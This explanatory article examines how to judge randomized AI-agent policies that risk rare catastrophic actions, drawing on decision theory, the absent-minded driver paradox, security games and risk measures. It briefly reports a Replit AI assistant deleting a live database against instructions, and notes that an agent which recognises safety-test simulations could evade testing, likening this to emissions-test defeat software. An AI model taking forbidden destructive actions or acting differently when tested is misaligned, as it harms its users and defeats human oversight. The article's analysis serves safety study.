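# Evaluating randomized policies of AI agents when a single sampled action can be catastrophic

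## What is a randomized policy, and why is it hard to judge?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation. The agent can be a person, a robot or an AI agent, which is a program that uses an AI model to take actions such as running commands or moving money. A deterministic policy fixes one action for each situation, while a randomized policy fixes only the probabilities of several actions and selects one by chance. Many AI agents follow randomized policies. Such a policy can do well on average and still have a small probability of causing severe harm. Whether it is a good policy then depends partly on whether one judges it before or after an action is selected, because the probabilities may look acceptable even when the selected action does not.

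### A commuter with a coin

A commuter has two ways to get to work. The back road takes 30 minutes every day. The motorway takes 20 minutes on nine days out of ten and 60 minutes on the tenth, when there is a jam. "Always take the motorway" is a deterministic policy, even though the commuter cannot know in advance how long the drive will take. "Toss a coin, and take the motorway on heads and the back road on tails" is a randomized policy. The chance event that selects the action, here the coin toss, is called the draw. The coin policy is also a mixture, because it follows one policy with a given probability (here one half) and another policy otherwise.

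Each policy has an outcome distribution, which gives the probabilities of all final results, with the chance in the draw and the chance in the world combined. Under the coin policy the drive lasts 30 minutes with probability 0.5, 20 minutes with probability 0.45 and 60 minutes with probability 0.05. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *“Dice”-sion making under uncertainty*, give the general rule. Write X and Y for the uncertain results of two policies and θ for the probability of following the first. The probability that the mixture yields a result of at most x is then

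F(x) = θ·F_X(x) + (1 − θ)·F_Y(x),

where F_X and F_Y give the same probability under each policy alone. The formula averages probabilities and leaves the results themselves alone. A doctor who tosses a coin between two drugs gives no patient half a dose of each. (Medicine is also where coin-tossing sits worst with most people: *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) accepts randomized policies in most applications but names the treatment of a patient as a case where they may be inappropriate.)

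In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, a policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in situation s. The probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a robot that goes left, down, right or up with probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 in one place, and with different probabilities in another. A deterministic policy is the special case in which, in each situation, one action has probability 1 and the rest have probability 0.

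### The draw and the world

*Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) points out that under a randomized policy, both the action and what follows from it are random. When the commuter arrives late, it is because the coin came up heads and the motorway was jammed. A deterministic policy would remove the randomness of the coin flip but not that of the traffic.

Experiments can partly separate the effects of chance in an agent's sampling from those of chance in its environment. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeatedly gave the same tasks to agents that operate a desktop computer. One strong agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. The researchers then switched off random sampling in three smaller models. Two became more reliable, solving a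 net 20 and 19 more tasks in every run, while the third, a Qwen model, became less reliable by 20 tasks. In a separate test, they left the agents' sampling alone and made cosmetic changes to the computer environment, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably solved a net 20 fewer tasks. Both sources of chance therefore matter, and switching off sampling does not by itself make an agent reliable, because it may fix the agent on a worse course of action.

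An AI agent's own randomness has several sources, the most common being the language model inside it. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls what Anthropic's developer documentation has called the "amount of randomness injected into the response". A single action can depend on hundreds of these picks. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) finds that they can lead a capable agent away from an approach that usually succeeds, and that this drift builds up gradually over a run. The finding assumes that no hidden factor affects both the chance differences between runs and whether the runs succeed.

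Setting the temperature to zero is only a partial remedy for this randomness. Some models no longer offer the setting. For example, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported on Claude Opus 4.7. Even at zero, outputs can vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports low consistency across all 15 models it tested, with five runs per task at temperature zero wherever the model allowed it. One reason is that the number of requests a server handles together varies with its load, and this variation changes the output. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, attributes this finding to the company Thinking Machines Lab. Whether server load counts as part of the draw or part of the world is partly a convention, and depends on whether one takes the server to belong to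 the agent.

Engineers can make the draw repeatable without removing it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that accepts a seed, a number that fixes all the random picks, so that the same request gives the same answer even at a temperature above zero. This helps an engineer replay a disaster, but it helps much less in deciding whether to deploy the agent, because anyone who does not know what a given seed will produce faces the same odds as before.

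Randomness can also be deliberate. Agents that are still learning often explore by occasionally taking a random action to see what happens, and a simple exploration rule is as likely to choose a dangerous action as any other. Designers also sometimes add randomness because it helps. *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs* (2020) gives a small example in which the agent cannot tell some situations apart. Any deterministic policy that responds only to the current observation reaches the goal with probability at most 0.5, while a policy that gives both available actions some probability reaches it with probability 1.

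### Safe, Gamble and Sampler

Three invented policies make the difficulty precise. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to tidy up its main database, and there is a risk that the agent will delete it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a real case in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Safe is a deterministic policy worth 5 for certain. The agent works slowly and touches nothing that it has not copied first.

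Gamble is also deterministic. The agent always runs one fast clean-up command, which yields 10 with probability 0.999. With probability 0.001 the database has a hidden fault, the command destroys the data, and the result is minus 1,000.

Sampler is a randomized policy. With probability 0.999, the agent runs a harmless command worth 10. With probability 0.001, it runs a command worth -1,000 that is certain to delete everything.

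The expected value of a policy is the average of its results, with each result weighted by its probability. For Safe it is 5. For Gamble and for Sampler it is

0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 9.99 − 1 = 8.99.

Gamble and Sampler both yield 10 with probability 0.999 and minus 1,000 with probability 0.001, so they have the same outcome distribution. Yet under Gamble the agent never takes an action that is a bad bet by expected value, while under Sampler it sometimes takes one that nobody could defend. Replacing expected value with a more cautious measure of risk does not separate the two policies if the measure is law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on the outcome distribution. Delage and colleagues point out that law invariance makes a decision maker indifferent between uncertainty from the randomizing device and uncertainty from the chosen action. They add that this could be a problem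 when the decision maker sees the outcome of the device first.

The usual test scores also don't reflect how bad a failure is. Rabanser and colleagues measure how consistently an agent succeeds at a task by (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. If a result of 10 counts as success, Gamble and Sampler both score about 0.996 out of 1. They would still get that score if the rare failure were a misspelled file name.

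### Before the draw, after the draw, after the result

Someone adopts a randomized policy, a random draw selects an action, the agent carries it out, and a result follows. An evaluator can make a judgment at different points in this sequence.

In ex ante evaluation, we judge the policy by its outcome distribution before an action is drawn. In interim evaluation, we judge the selected action after the draw but before anyone knows its result. In ex post evaluation, we judge by results, either the one that occurred or each one that could occur, taken separately. (Some of the economics literature also uses "ex ante" and "ex post" randomization for a different distinction, which is whether the decision maker sees the draw before deciding or commits to a plan first.) If we use expected value wherever a result is still unknown, we get the following evaluations of the three policies.

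| | Safe | Gamble | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 5 | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| Interim | 5 | 8.99 | 10 or −1,000, depending on the draw |
| Ex post | 5 | 10 or −1,000 | 10 or −1,000 |

Ex ante, Gamble and Sampler tie, and both beat Safe. At the interim stage they differ. Gamble's command is still worth 8.99, more than Safe's 5, so the agent has no reason not to issue it. Sampler's selected action is either better than anything the other policies offer or so bad that anyone who saw it coming would stop it. Ex post, Gamble and Sampler look alike again. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the result that occurs is 10, which makes Safe look too cautious, but someone who judges the policies by their worst possible results will prefer Safe.

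The interim difference matters in practice because a monitor could inspect each action after the draw and replace it with Safe's action. If the monitor detects the deletion command every time, it prevents the disaster and raises Sampler's expected value to 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 5 = 9.995. The same monitor doesn't help with Gamble, because the agent issues the same command whether or not the hidden fault is there, and blocking it every time lowers the expected value to 5. Such safeguards exist, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists the rate at which they intercept prohibited actions among the fairly standard measures for testing agents. An evaluator who looks only at the outcome distribution without the monitor would miss that Sampler is much easier to repair than Gamble.

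Philosophers and economists disagree about which evaluation should govern the choice of a policy. The answer may depend on who is choosing. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma contrasts the user, who faces a single risky choice, with the designer, who is responsible for many such choices at once.

### What counts as a catastrophe

"Catastrophic" can mean a loss so large that ordinary gains do not offset it, or a loss that ends all later gains. People often treat these as the same, but they need different handling.

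A catastrophe can mean a loss that gains do not offset, but expected value lets gains offset losses. In the running example, a result of minus 1,000 cancels a hundred results of 10, but it lowers the average result by only 1 per use, while the gains add an average of 9.99. The loss would have to reach 4,990 to bring Gamble and Sampler down to Safe's level. Someone who still thinks Safe is the right choice can say that minus 1,000 understates the harm, or can refuse to trade the harm against gains at this rate.

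A common way to refuse is to limit the probability of disaster. In *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020) mark certain states as failures and look for the policy with the highest expected payoff among those that keep the probability of reaching a failure below a threshold. Expected payoff counts a catastrophe in proportion to its probability, which may give an unlikely one too little weight. Brázdil and colleagues overstate this when they justify the limit by saying that expected payoff ignores such catastrophes. Aviation uses a limit of this type, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the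 other 1%. Even their separate safety score needs a strict threshold, because it is based on the probability of a violation multiplied by a severity that cannot exceed 1, and Sampler would get 0.999.

A loss that ends all later gains is harder to quantify, because its size depends on how much the agent would otherwise have gained. A trading agent that empties its account can place no more trades. If that happens with 10,000 further uses ahead, each worth 5, the loss is 50,000, and the next use of Gamble or Sampler has an expected value of 9.99 − 50, or about minus 40. On the agent's last day of service, the same event prevents no later gains. No fixed penalty is right for both days, so the evaluator has to model the event that ends the gains and the gains it prevents. Deleting a database can fit either meaning of "catastrophic", since a firm with a backup recovers after a bad week, but a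 firm without one may go out of business.

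## When does an agent that maximizes expected value have reason to randomize?

In most situations it has none. An agent that cares only about expected value, and that could follow any of the policies it might mix, does at least as well by choosing the best of them and sticking to it. (Unknown probabilities are sometimes another reason to randomize, but that argument does not rest on expected value alone.)

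### A mixture is worth the average of its parts

Take two policies X and Y with expected values V(X) and V(Y), and the mixture that follows X with probability θ and Y otherwise. A mixture averages the probabilities of each result. Multiply each result by its averaged probability, add up the products, and the expected value comes out as

V(mixture) = θ·V(X) + (1 − θ)·V(Y).

Suppose X is at least as good as Y. Replacing V(Y) with V(X) on the right-hand side can't lower the sum, and the sum then equals V(X). So the mixture is worth at most V(X), and equals V(X) only if the two policies tie or θ is 1. The same argument works for any number of policies. For the commuter, the back road takes 30 minutes, while the motorway averages 24 and the coin policy averages 27, so flipping the coin helps only someone who would otherwise always take the back road.

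An agent that acts many times in a row could also randomize at every step, instead of once between complete plans, but this rarely helps either. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give a proof that they trace to Isbell in 1957. If the agent can meet a situation only once in a run, and its behaviour everywhere else is held fixed, the policy's expected value is linear in the probabilities of the actions in that situation. Moving all the probability to the action with the highest value therefore cannot lower the total. Repeating this for each situation turns the randomized policy into a deterministic one that is worth at least as much. Even an agent that has to experiment can usually try things in a fixed order.

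Sampler does badly by this standard. It mixes two policies, always running the harmless command (worth 10) and always running the deletion command (worth minus 1,000), so its value is their weighted average, 8.99. Always running the harmless command is worth 1.01 more and eliminates the risk of deletion. Gamble can't be improved this way because its randomness comes from the environment, not from how the agent chooses its action.

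An agent that does not know which command is harmful does equally well by randomizing or by making a fixed choice, so its ignorance is not a reason to prefer Sampler. Suppose it has 1,000 commands that look alike, and exactly one of them deletes everything. Drawing a command at random is then worth 8.99, and so is always picking the seventeenth on the list. Even partial knowledge is enough to do better, since a monitor like the one described earlier raises the value even if it catches the deletion command only some of the time.

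A more practical defence is that nobody can edit the policy so precisely. A language model's probabilities come from training, and a developer may have no way to set the probability of one command to zero while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour. Always taking the most likely action would work for Sampler, whose harmless command has probability 0.999, but it doesn't work for every agent. One of the models that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested became less reliable when they switched off its sampling. So Sampler is defensible only if the agent can neither identify the bad action nor exclude it, and then because it is the best policy available, not because it randomizes.

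The averaging argument requires that the value of an action not depend on how likely the agent is to take it, and that the agent be free to choose any part of the mixture outright. The first condition fails under certain kinds of forgetting, or when an opponent studies the agent's policy. The second fails under a limit on expected harm, which can forbid a policy while allowing a mixture that contains it.

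### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a "disastrous area" and is worth 0. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all this while he is planning.

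A deterministic plan must prescribe the same action at both junctions, since the driver can't tell them apart. Always exiting takes him to the disastrous area, and always driving on takes him to the motel, which is worth 1, so always driving on is the best deterministic plan. Tossing a single coin at the bar to choose between these plans doesn't help, because the expected value is an average of the two plans' values and so is at most 1.

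He can, however, toss a coin at each junction. If he drives on with probability p each time, he takes the first exit with probability 1 − p, takes the second with probability p(1 − p), and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

V(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p².

A fair coin gives an expected value of 1.25. The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3, where the slope of the curve, 4 − 6p, is zero. Randomizing helps because it gives the driver some chance of driving on at one junction and exiting at the next, which no deterministic plan lets him do.

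The straight line in the proof has become a curve because the driver can meet the same situation twice in one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein call this kind of forgetting absentmindedness. They prove that other kinds, such as forgetting what one saw or did earlier, never make randomizing strictly better on their own. With absentmindedness, there are always payoffs that make randomizing strictly better, for example, payoffs that reward a result requiring different actions at two points the agent can't tell apart. The agent in the earlier example that could be certain of reaching its goal only by randomizing was also absentminded, since it responded to its current observation and kept no record of where it had been.

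The driver's best plan takes the disastrous first exit one time in three, gets him home two times in nine, and leaves him at the motel four times in nine. These odds are acceptable by expected value because the disaster is only 1 worse than the motel. If the first exit is worth −D instead of 0, and p is the probability of driving on at each exit, the plan is worth −D + (D + 4)p − 3p². The best p is then (D + 4)/6, which reaches 1 when D is 2. If the first exit is any worse than that, the driver should never exit, and his best plan is deterministic again. Absentmindedness can therefore justify risking a mild disaster, but not a first exit worth −1,000.

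Memory would also help the driver far more than a coin does. If he could count junctions, he would get home every time and earn 4, but Piccione and Rubinstein assume he has no notes or other memory aids.

Since a computer program can usually keep a log, it may seem odd to worry about forgetful AI agents. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, describe several cases where the forgetting is deliberate or unavoidable. A driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a major error may have no permission to store information about that human. Copies of one program may run on many machines that are out of contact with each other. The researchers give the example of a system that recommends content on people's phones and has to act for a day without communicating. If every copy follows the same deterministic policy,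 every user sees the same content and the system's owners learn very little. Random draws spread the experiment across the phones. (A central server could do the same with a fixed list of who sees what.)

Testing an agent's safety in a simulation is another case. The test is informative only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world, so it also has to forget whether it has been in a simulation before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent that can tell the difference to the Volkswagen software that detected emissions tests.

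Finding the best policy for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. The 2026 researchers built 61 test problems and found that Gurobi, a widely used commercial optimizer, could solve only tiny ones. For larger problems they settled for policies that the agent could not improve by changing its action on a single occasion. Such a policy may not be the best one. A long argument about the driver centres on the same standard.

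### Does the plan still look best at the junction?

Suppose the driver has settled on driving on with probability 2/3, and he now comes to a junction. He asks himself how likely it is to be the first. If he made the trip many times, he would reach the first junction on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. So 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5, of all the junctions he meets are first junctions. He then reconsiders p, on the assumption that he will use the new value both here and at any junction still to come. His expected value is

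(3/5)·(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)·(p + 4(1 − p)).

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. The driver's preferences have not changed, and he has learned nothing he did not already expect at the bar, yet he now wants to abandon his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox.

If the driver gives in and exits more often, he should be more confident that he is at the first junction, which changes the calculation again. His plan is consistent with his belief about where he is only when he exits with probability 5/9. Evaluated before he leaves the bar, that policy is worth 32/27, or about 1.19, so revising the original plan loses him a ninth of its value.

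Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that there is no paradox or inconsistency. They accept that the driver weighs different things at the bar and on the road. But at a junction he controls only what he does there, and he has to take his behaviour at the other junction as given. Suppose that behaviour is p = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for an average of (2/5)·4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 2 at the first junction, because he will exit at the next one with probability 1/3 and earn 4, and otherwise earn 1. At the second junction it is worth 1, so the average is (3/5)·2 + (2/5)·1 = 8/5. The actions tie, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), a companion note by the three, repeats the conclusion that the decision that is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

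Piccione and Rubinstein, in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), were not persuaded that this is the only correct way to think. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now should treat that as no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. This seems a fair question, particularly if the driver is a program that will run the same code at the next junction.

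Checking one action at a time can also let inferior policies pass. Wei Dai points this out in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, and adds that if the driver has no coin, there may be no policy that passes. If he always drives on, he is equally likely to be at either junction, and exiting seems better, with an expected payoff of 2 compared with 1 for driving on. If he always exits, he must be at the first junction, and he would do better to drive on and exit at the next. Wei Dai proposes that the driver remember the plan he made at the start, or work it out again, and carry it out.

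Most of the other replies also recommend the original plan. Halpern lets the driver reconsider only at the first junction, where the original calculation still applies. Gilboa treats the driver as two separate agents, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as fixed. Piccione and Rubinstein object that two such agents could also settle into a pattern in which one always exits and the other always drives on, for an average payoff of 2 that the real driver cannot achieve. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) largely supports Aumann and colleagues and describes the danger of abandoning the plan as only apparent. Milano and Perea still regard the conflict as a serious problem and offer two resolutions.

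Much of this matters less to someone who designs an agent in advance than it does to the driver. The designer chooses a policy before the agent acts, as the driver does at the bar, and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves say that committing to the plan that is best at that point is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The dispute matters for agents that replan as they act. Depending on how such an agent reasons about its own later choices, it may keep to a policy with an expected value of 4/3 or end up with one whose expected value is 32/27.

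### An opponent who knows the policy

A guard has two sites to protect and can be at only one of them. An attacker will strike one site tonight, causing a loss of 100 if the site is unguarded and no loss if the guard is there. The attacker has watched long enough to know the guard's policy, but does not know where the guard is tonight.

If the guard always stands at the north site, the attacker strikes the south site and the loss is 100. If the guard instead stands at the north site with probability g and at the south site otherwise, the expected loss is 100(1 − g) from a strike in the north and 100g from a strike in the south. The attacker chooses the strike with the larger expected loss, so the guard does best by making the two equal. This happens at g = 1/2, where the expected loss is 50, half the worst-case loss of any deterministic policy.

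The averaging proof does not apply here because the attacker responds to the guard's probabilities. If the attacker had already picked a site and the guard could not change that choice, the guard would have no reason to randomize.

The whole gain from randomizing depends on keeping the draw secret. An attacker who sees where the guard is will always strike the empty site, and the loss returns to 100. If the attacker finds out with probability ℓ, the expected loss is 50 + 50ℓ. Similarly, an attacker who obtains an AI agent's random seed and can run the same software on the same inputs can predict the agent's random choices.

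The gain from randomizing also shrinks when one site matters far more than the other. Suppose the loss is 1,000 in the north and 10 in the south. A guard who always stands in the north loses 10. The best randomized policy has the guard in the north with probability 1,000/1,010, and its expected loss is about 9.90. Few people would leave the catastrophic site open on one night in 101 to save 0.10 on average.

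Security agencies have applied this kind of reasoning. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes ARMOR, a program for placing checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, which assigns armed air marshals to flights. Both programs model a defender who commits to a randomized policy and an attacker who observes the probabilities before responding.

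Keeping an enemy guessing is not the only reason to commit to a random policy. Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game between two players whose interests partly agree. The leader chooses a or b and the follower chooses c or d. The payoffs, with the leader's first, are:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the leader commits to a, the follower picks c and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to b, the follower picks d and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to an even chance of a and b, the follower is indifferent between c and d. Tilting the odds slightly towards b makes d the follower's better choice, and the leader then gets about 2.5 on average. Here, too, the follower has to choose without seeing the draw. A follower who saw it would pick c after a and d after b, so the leader would average about 1.5, which is less than the 2 from committing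 to b.

Most models of this kind assume that the draw stays completely secret, including those behind the deployed systems reviewed in *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015). The paper gives an example with four targets and two guards. If the attacker sees nothing, the defender does best to cover the first two targets with probability 2/3 each and the last two with probability 1/3 each, for an expected payoff of 0. Now suppose the attacker can see whether the first target has a guard. If the defender produces those probabilities by covering either the first pair or the last pair, the attacker learns where both guards are, and the expected payoff falls to −4/3. Randomizing over all six possible pairs of targets, with the same coverage of each target, gives −8/9.

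The best policy has an expected value of −1/3. It keeps one guard permanently at the target the attacker can see and randomizes only the other guard's position. In this example, the defender should therefore randomize only where the attacker cannot look.

None of this justifies Sampler's randomizing. Nobody is attacking the company's database, and Sampler gains nothing by being unpredictable about whether it will delete the database.

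### A limit on expected harm

A limit on the probability of catastrophe, such as the one Brázdil and colleagues impose, is usually modeled with a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Altman. A Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions in which the current situation and the agent's action determine the probabilities of what comes next. In the constrained version, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep some expected cost below a limit. The probability of catastrophe is an expected cost if a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0.

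Suppose the company's agent can follow Safe or Gamble, and the probability of losing the database may not exceed 0.0005. Gamble has a probability of 0.001, which is too high, so Safe is the best permitted deterministic policy and is worth 5. An even mixture of the two has a probability of 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005, which is exactly at the limit. It is worth

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 8.99 = 6.995.

This is consistent with the averaging proof. The mixture is still worth less than Gamble alone, but the limit rules out Gamble alone. If the agent follows Gamble with probability w, the catastrophe probability is 0.001w and the value is 5 + 3.99w, so the best policy uses the largest w that the limit allows. Even if the agent had more policies to choose from, the best permitted mixture would never need more than two of them, as long as there is only one limit. On a graph of value against catastrophe probability,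 each deterministic policy is a point and the mixtures fill in the space between the points. The best permitted mixture is either one of these points or on a line between two of them.

Suppose that instead of setting a limit, the company charges the agent an extra amount for each catastrophe, on top of the loss of 1,000. Gamble is best if the extra charge is below 3,990, and Safe is best if it is above. At exactly 3,990, the two actions and every mixture of them tie. The agent never has a strict reason to randomize under a penalty, because the penalty is part of the expected value it maximizes. The limit gives the agent such a reason because it is a hard cutoff, which Gamble exceeds and Safe leaves entirely unused.

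Whether the 6.995 is a real gain depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the policy before the draw, the mixture qualifies. If it applies to every action that the agent takes, the mixture fails, because half the time the agent knowingly runs a command with twice the permitted probability of disaster. The other half of the time it runs no risk at all, but that does not make the risky command any safer. Gamble's command is then forbidden however rarely the agent draws it, and the best policy is Safe, worth 5. The advantage of randomizing is gone. (Whether a limit should cover each action or a whole run is a further problem once the agent acts repeatedly.)

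A company with many databases can get the same average without randomizing by using the fast command on every second one. It can do better if it knows anything about which ones are more likely to have faults. Suppose half of its databases are old, with a fault probability of 0.0018, and half are new, with a probability of 0.0002. The average is still 0.001. If the agent uses the fast command only on the new databases, each use is worth 9.798, and the policy is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9.798 = 7.399, which is more than the mixture is worth. The overall probability of catastrophe falls to 0.0001, and the probability for any single command is at most 0.0002, so the policy also meets the limit on every action.

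## Can a risk-averse criterion prefer a randomized policy to every deterministic one?

The expected value of a mixture is the average of the expected values of its parts, so an agent that maximizes expected value rarely has reason to randomize. If a cautious agent judges policies by something other than expected value, this argument no longer settles whether it can prefer a mixture. Some well-known risk measures rate a mixture as safer than every policy in it, but most never do, including conditional value-at-risk, a standard measure of rare and severe losses.

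### Measures of risk

A risk measure turns an outcome distribution into one number, and a higher number means more risk. Royset's *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2024) traces these measures to finance, where banks and insurers needed to know how much money to hold against future losses. Engineers and statisticians have since adopted them.

The simplest risk measure is the expected loss, which is the negative of the expected value. It is −5 for Safe and −8.99 for Gamble, so Gamble is less risky by this measure. A cautious person will probably want a measure that gives more weight to the one case in 1,000 where Gamble destroys the database.

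Law invariance gives Gamble and Sampler the same risk. It also determines the risk of a mixture, which is the measure applied to the mixture's outcome distribution. Delage and colleagues prove that this is the only law-invariant way to extend a measure from deterministic to randomized policies.

A measure ρ is convex if spreading money over two investments never makes the risk higher than the average of their separate risks. For payoffs X and Y and a share θ between 0 and 1,

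ρ(θX + (1 − θ)Y) ≤ θ·ρ(X) + (1 − θ)·ρ(Y).

A coherent risk measure is convex and meets three other conditions: a policy that does at least as well as another in every case is never riskier, adding a sure gain of 1 lowers the risk by 1, and doubling every result doubles the risk.

### Blending payoffs is not the same as drawing a policy

The sum θX + (1 − θ)Y in the definition of convexity describes taking a share of each payoff, not choosing one at random, so convexity isn't a reason to randomize. Suppose a farmer's wheat earns 100 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one, rice does the opposite, and dry and wet years are equally likely. Planting half the field with each crop is a hedge, because the field then earns 50 whatever the weather. If the farmer instead tosses a coin to choose one crop for the whole field, it earns 100 or nothing with equal probability, so the risk is the same as if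 the farmer planted wheat every year.

Wang and Wu (2022), in *Quasi-convexity in mixtures for generalized rank-dependent functions*, make the same point with variance, the average squared distance of a result from the mean. Blending two payoffs tends to reduce variance, while drawing one of two distributions tends to increase it. The variance of a mixture is

θ·Var(X) + (1 − θ)·Var(Y) + θ(1 − θ)·(E[X] − E[Y])²,

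where E stands for the expected value. The last term is the variability that the draw itself adds. A coin toss between a certain 0 and a certain 100 has a variance of 2,500, although neither part varies at all.

Under any convex, law-invariant measure, a mixture is at least as risky as a blend in the same proportions. Delage and colleagues prove this with an argument that can be pictured as a spinner, where a share θ of the dial selects X and the rest selects Y. Rotating the dial changes which spins select X but not the outcome distribution, so every rotated version of the mixture has the same risk. The average payoff over all the rotations is the blend, and by convexity, averaging payoffs does not raise the risk. An agent that can blend its options freely therefore never needs to draw between them. *An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (2026) starts from an axiom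 about a fair coin and derives measures under which the risk of a blend is at most the average risk of its parts, and the risk of a mixture is at least that average.

But many choices can't be blended. A firm can't build half of one factory and half of another, and an agent can't run half of a deletion command. For such choices, convexity alone does not rule out a gain from randomizing.

### The condition under which randomizing never helps

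A risk measure is mixture-quasiconcave if a mixture is never less risky than the less risky of its two parts:

ρ(mixture of X and Y) ≥ min{ρ(X), ρ(Y)}.

Delage and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are known and the risk measure is mixture-quasiconcave, some deterministic policy always does at least as well as the best randomized one, even if the options cannot be blended. A randomized policy's outcome distribution is a weighted average of the distributions of the deterministic policies it draws from. Mixture-quasiconcavity implies that the randomized policy's risk is no lower than the lowest risk among those policies, so the agent loses nothing by always following the least risky one.

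The converse also holds. If a measure is not mixture-quasiconcave, there are two policies whose mixture is less risky than either, and an agent limited to those two lowers its risk by randomizing. This follows almost directly from the definition, so the useful task is to determine which measures are mixture-quasiconcave.

### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a specified worst share of cases. It is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk or superquantile (Royset's term). It suits the running example because it focuses on the rare bad cases and accounts for how bad they are.

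Take the worst 1% of cases. Safe always gains 5, so its CVaR is −5. Gamble's disaster has a probability of 0.1%, so disasters make up a tenth of its worst 1%, and the other nine-tenths are ordinary gains of 10. Its CVaR is

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × (−10) = 91.

An even mixture of Safe and Gamble has half the probability of disaster, so disasters make up only a twentieth of its worst 1%. The remaining cases are ones in which the agent follows Safe, because a gain of 5 is worse than a gain of 10. The mixture's CVaR is

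0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × (−5) = 45.25.

The average of 91 and −5 is 43, so the mixture is a little riskier than the average of its parts and much riskier than Safe. Over the worst 0.05% of cases, the average loss is 1,000 for both Gamble and the mixture, so a stricter evaluator who considered only those cases would see no benefit in the mixture over Gamble.

The mixture's CVaR can never be below the average of its parts, and a formula for CVaR as a minimum shows why. Cheng and Jaimungal (2022), in *Distributional dynamic risk measures in Markov decision processes*, use it as follows. Write L for the loss and β for the worst share of cases. Then

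CVaR = min over s of { s + E[max(L − s, 0)] / β }.

The number s is a threshold, and its best value marks where the worst cases begin. For any fixed s, the expression in braces is an expected value, so its value for a mixture is the average of its values for the two parts. The mixture must use the same s for both parts, while each part evaluated separately can use its own best s, so the mixture's minimum is at least the average of the two separate minimums. That average is at least the smaller of the two, so CVaR is mixture-quasiconcave.

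In the example, the best threshold is −10 for Gamble and −5 for both Safe and the mixture. At a threshold of −5, the expression is 95.5 for Gamble, compared with 91 at −10, and −5 for Safe. The average of 95.5 and −5 is 45.25, the same figure as before.

Mixing two policies that score equally on a risk-averse criterion can even produce a worse score. Delage and colleagues compare a policy that always loses 1 with a policy that loses 2 with probability 0.25 and otherwise loses nothing. Averaged over the worst half of cases, each policy loses 1, but a policy that picks between them with equal probability loses 1.25.

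All this assumes that the agent minimizes risk. An agent that instead maximizes expected value under a cap on CVaR can still have a reason to randomize, just as it can under a cap on the probability of catastrophe. For example, a CVaR cap of 50 rules out Gamble but allows the even mixture.

### Which measures can favour a mixture?

The argument for CVaR also applies to any measure that equals the minimum of a family of expected values. Variance is one such measure, because the variance of X is the minimum of E[(X − t)²] over t.

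Delage and colleagues list many measures that never favour a mixture, including expected utility. Expected utility assigns every result a number for how good or bad it is and averages the numbers, so a mixture again gets the average of its parts' scores. This holds however low the number for a disaster is, so extreme fear of a disaster is not in itself a reason to randomize.

The list also includes:

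- spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR over different worst shares
- the worst possible loss
- the entropic risk measure, (1/k)·ln E[e^(−kX)], where a larger k means more caution
- value-at-risk, the loss that a policy exceeds in no more than a stated share of cases
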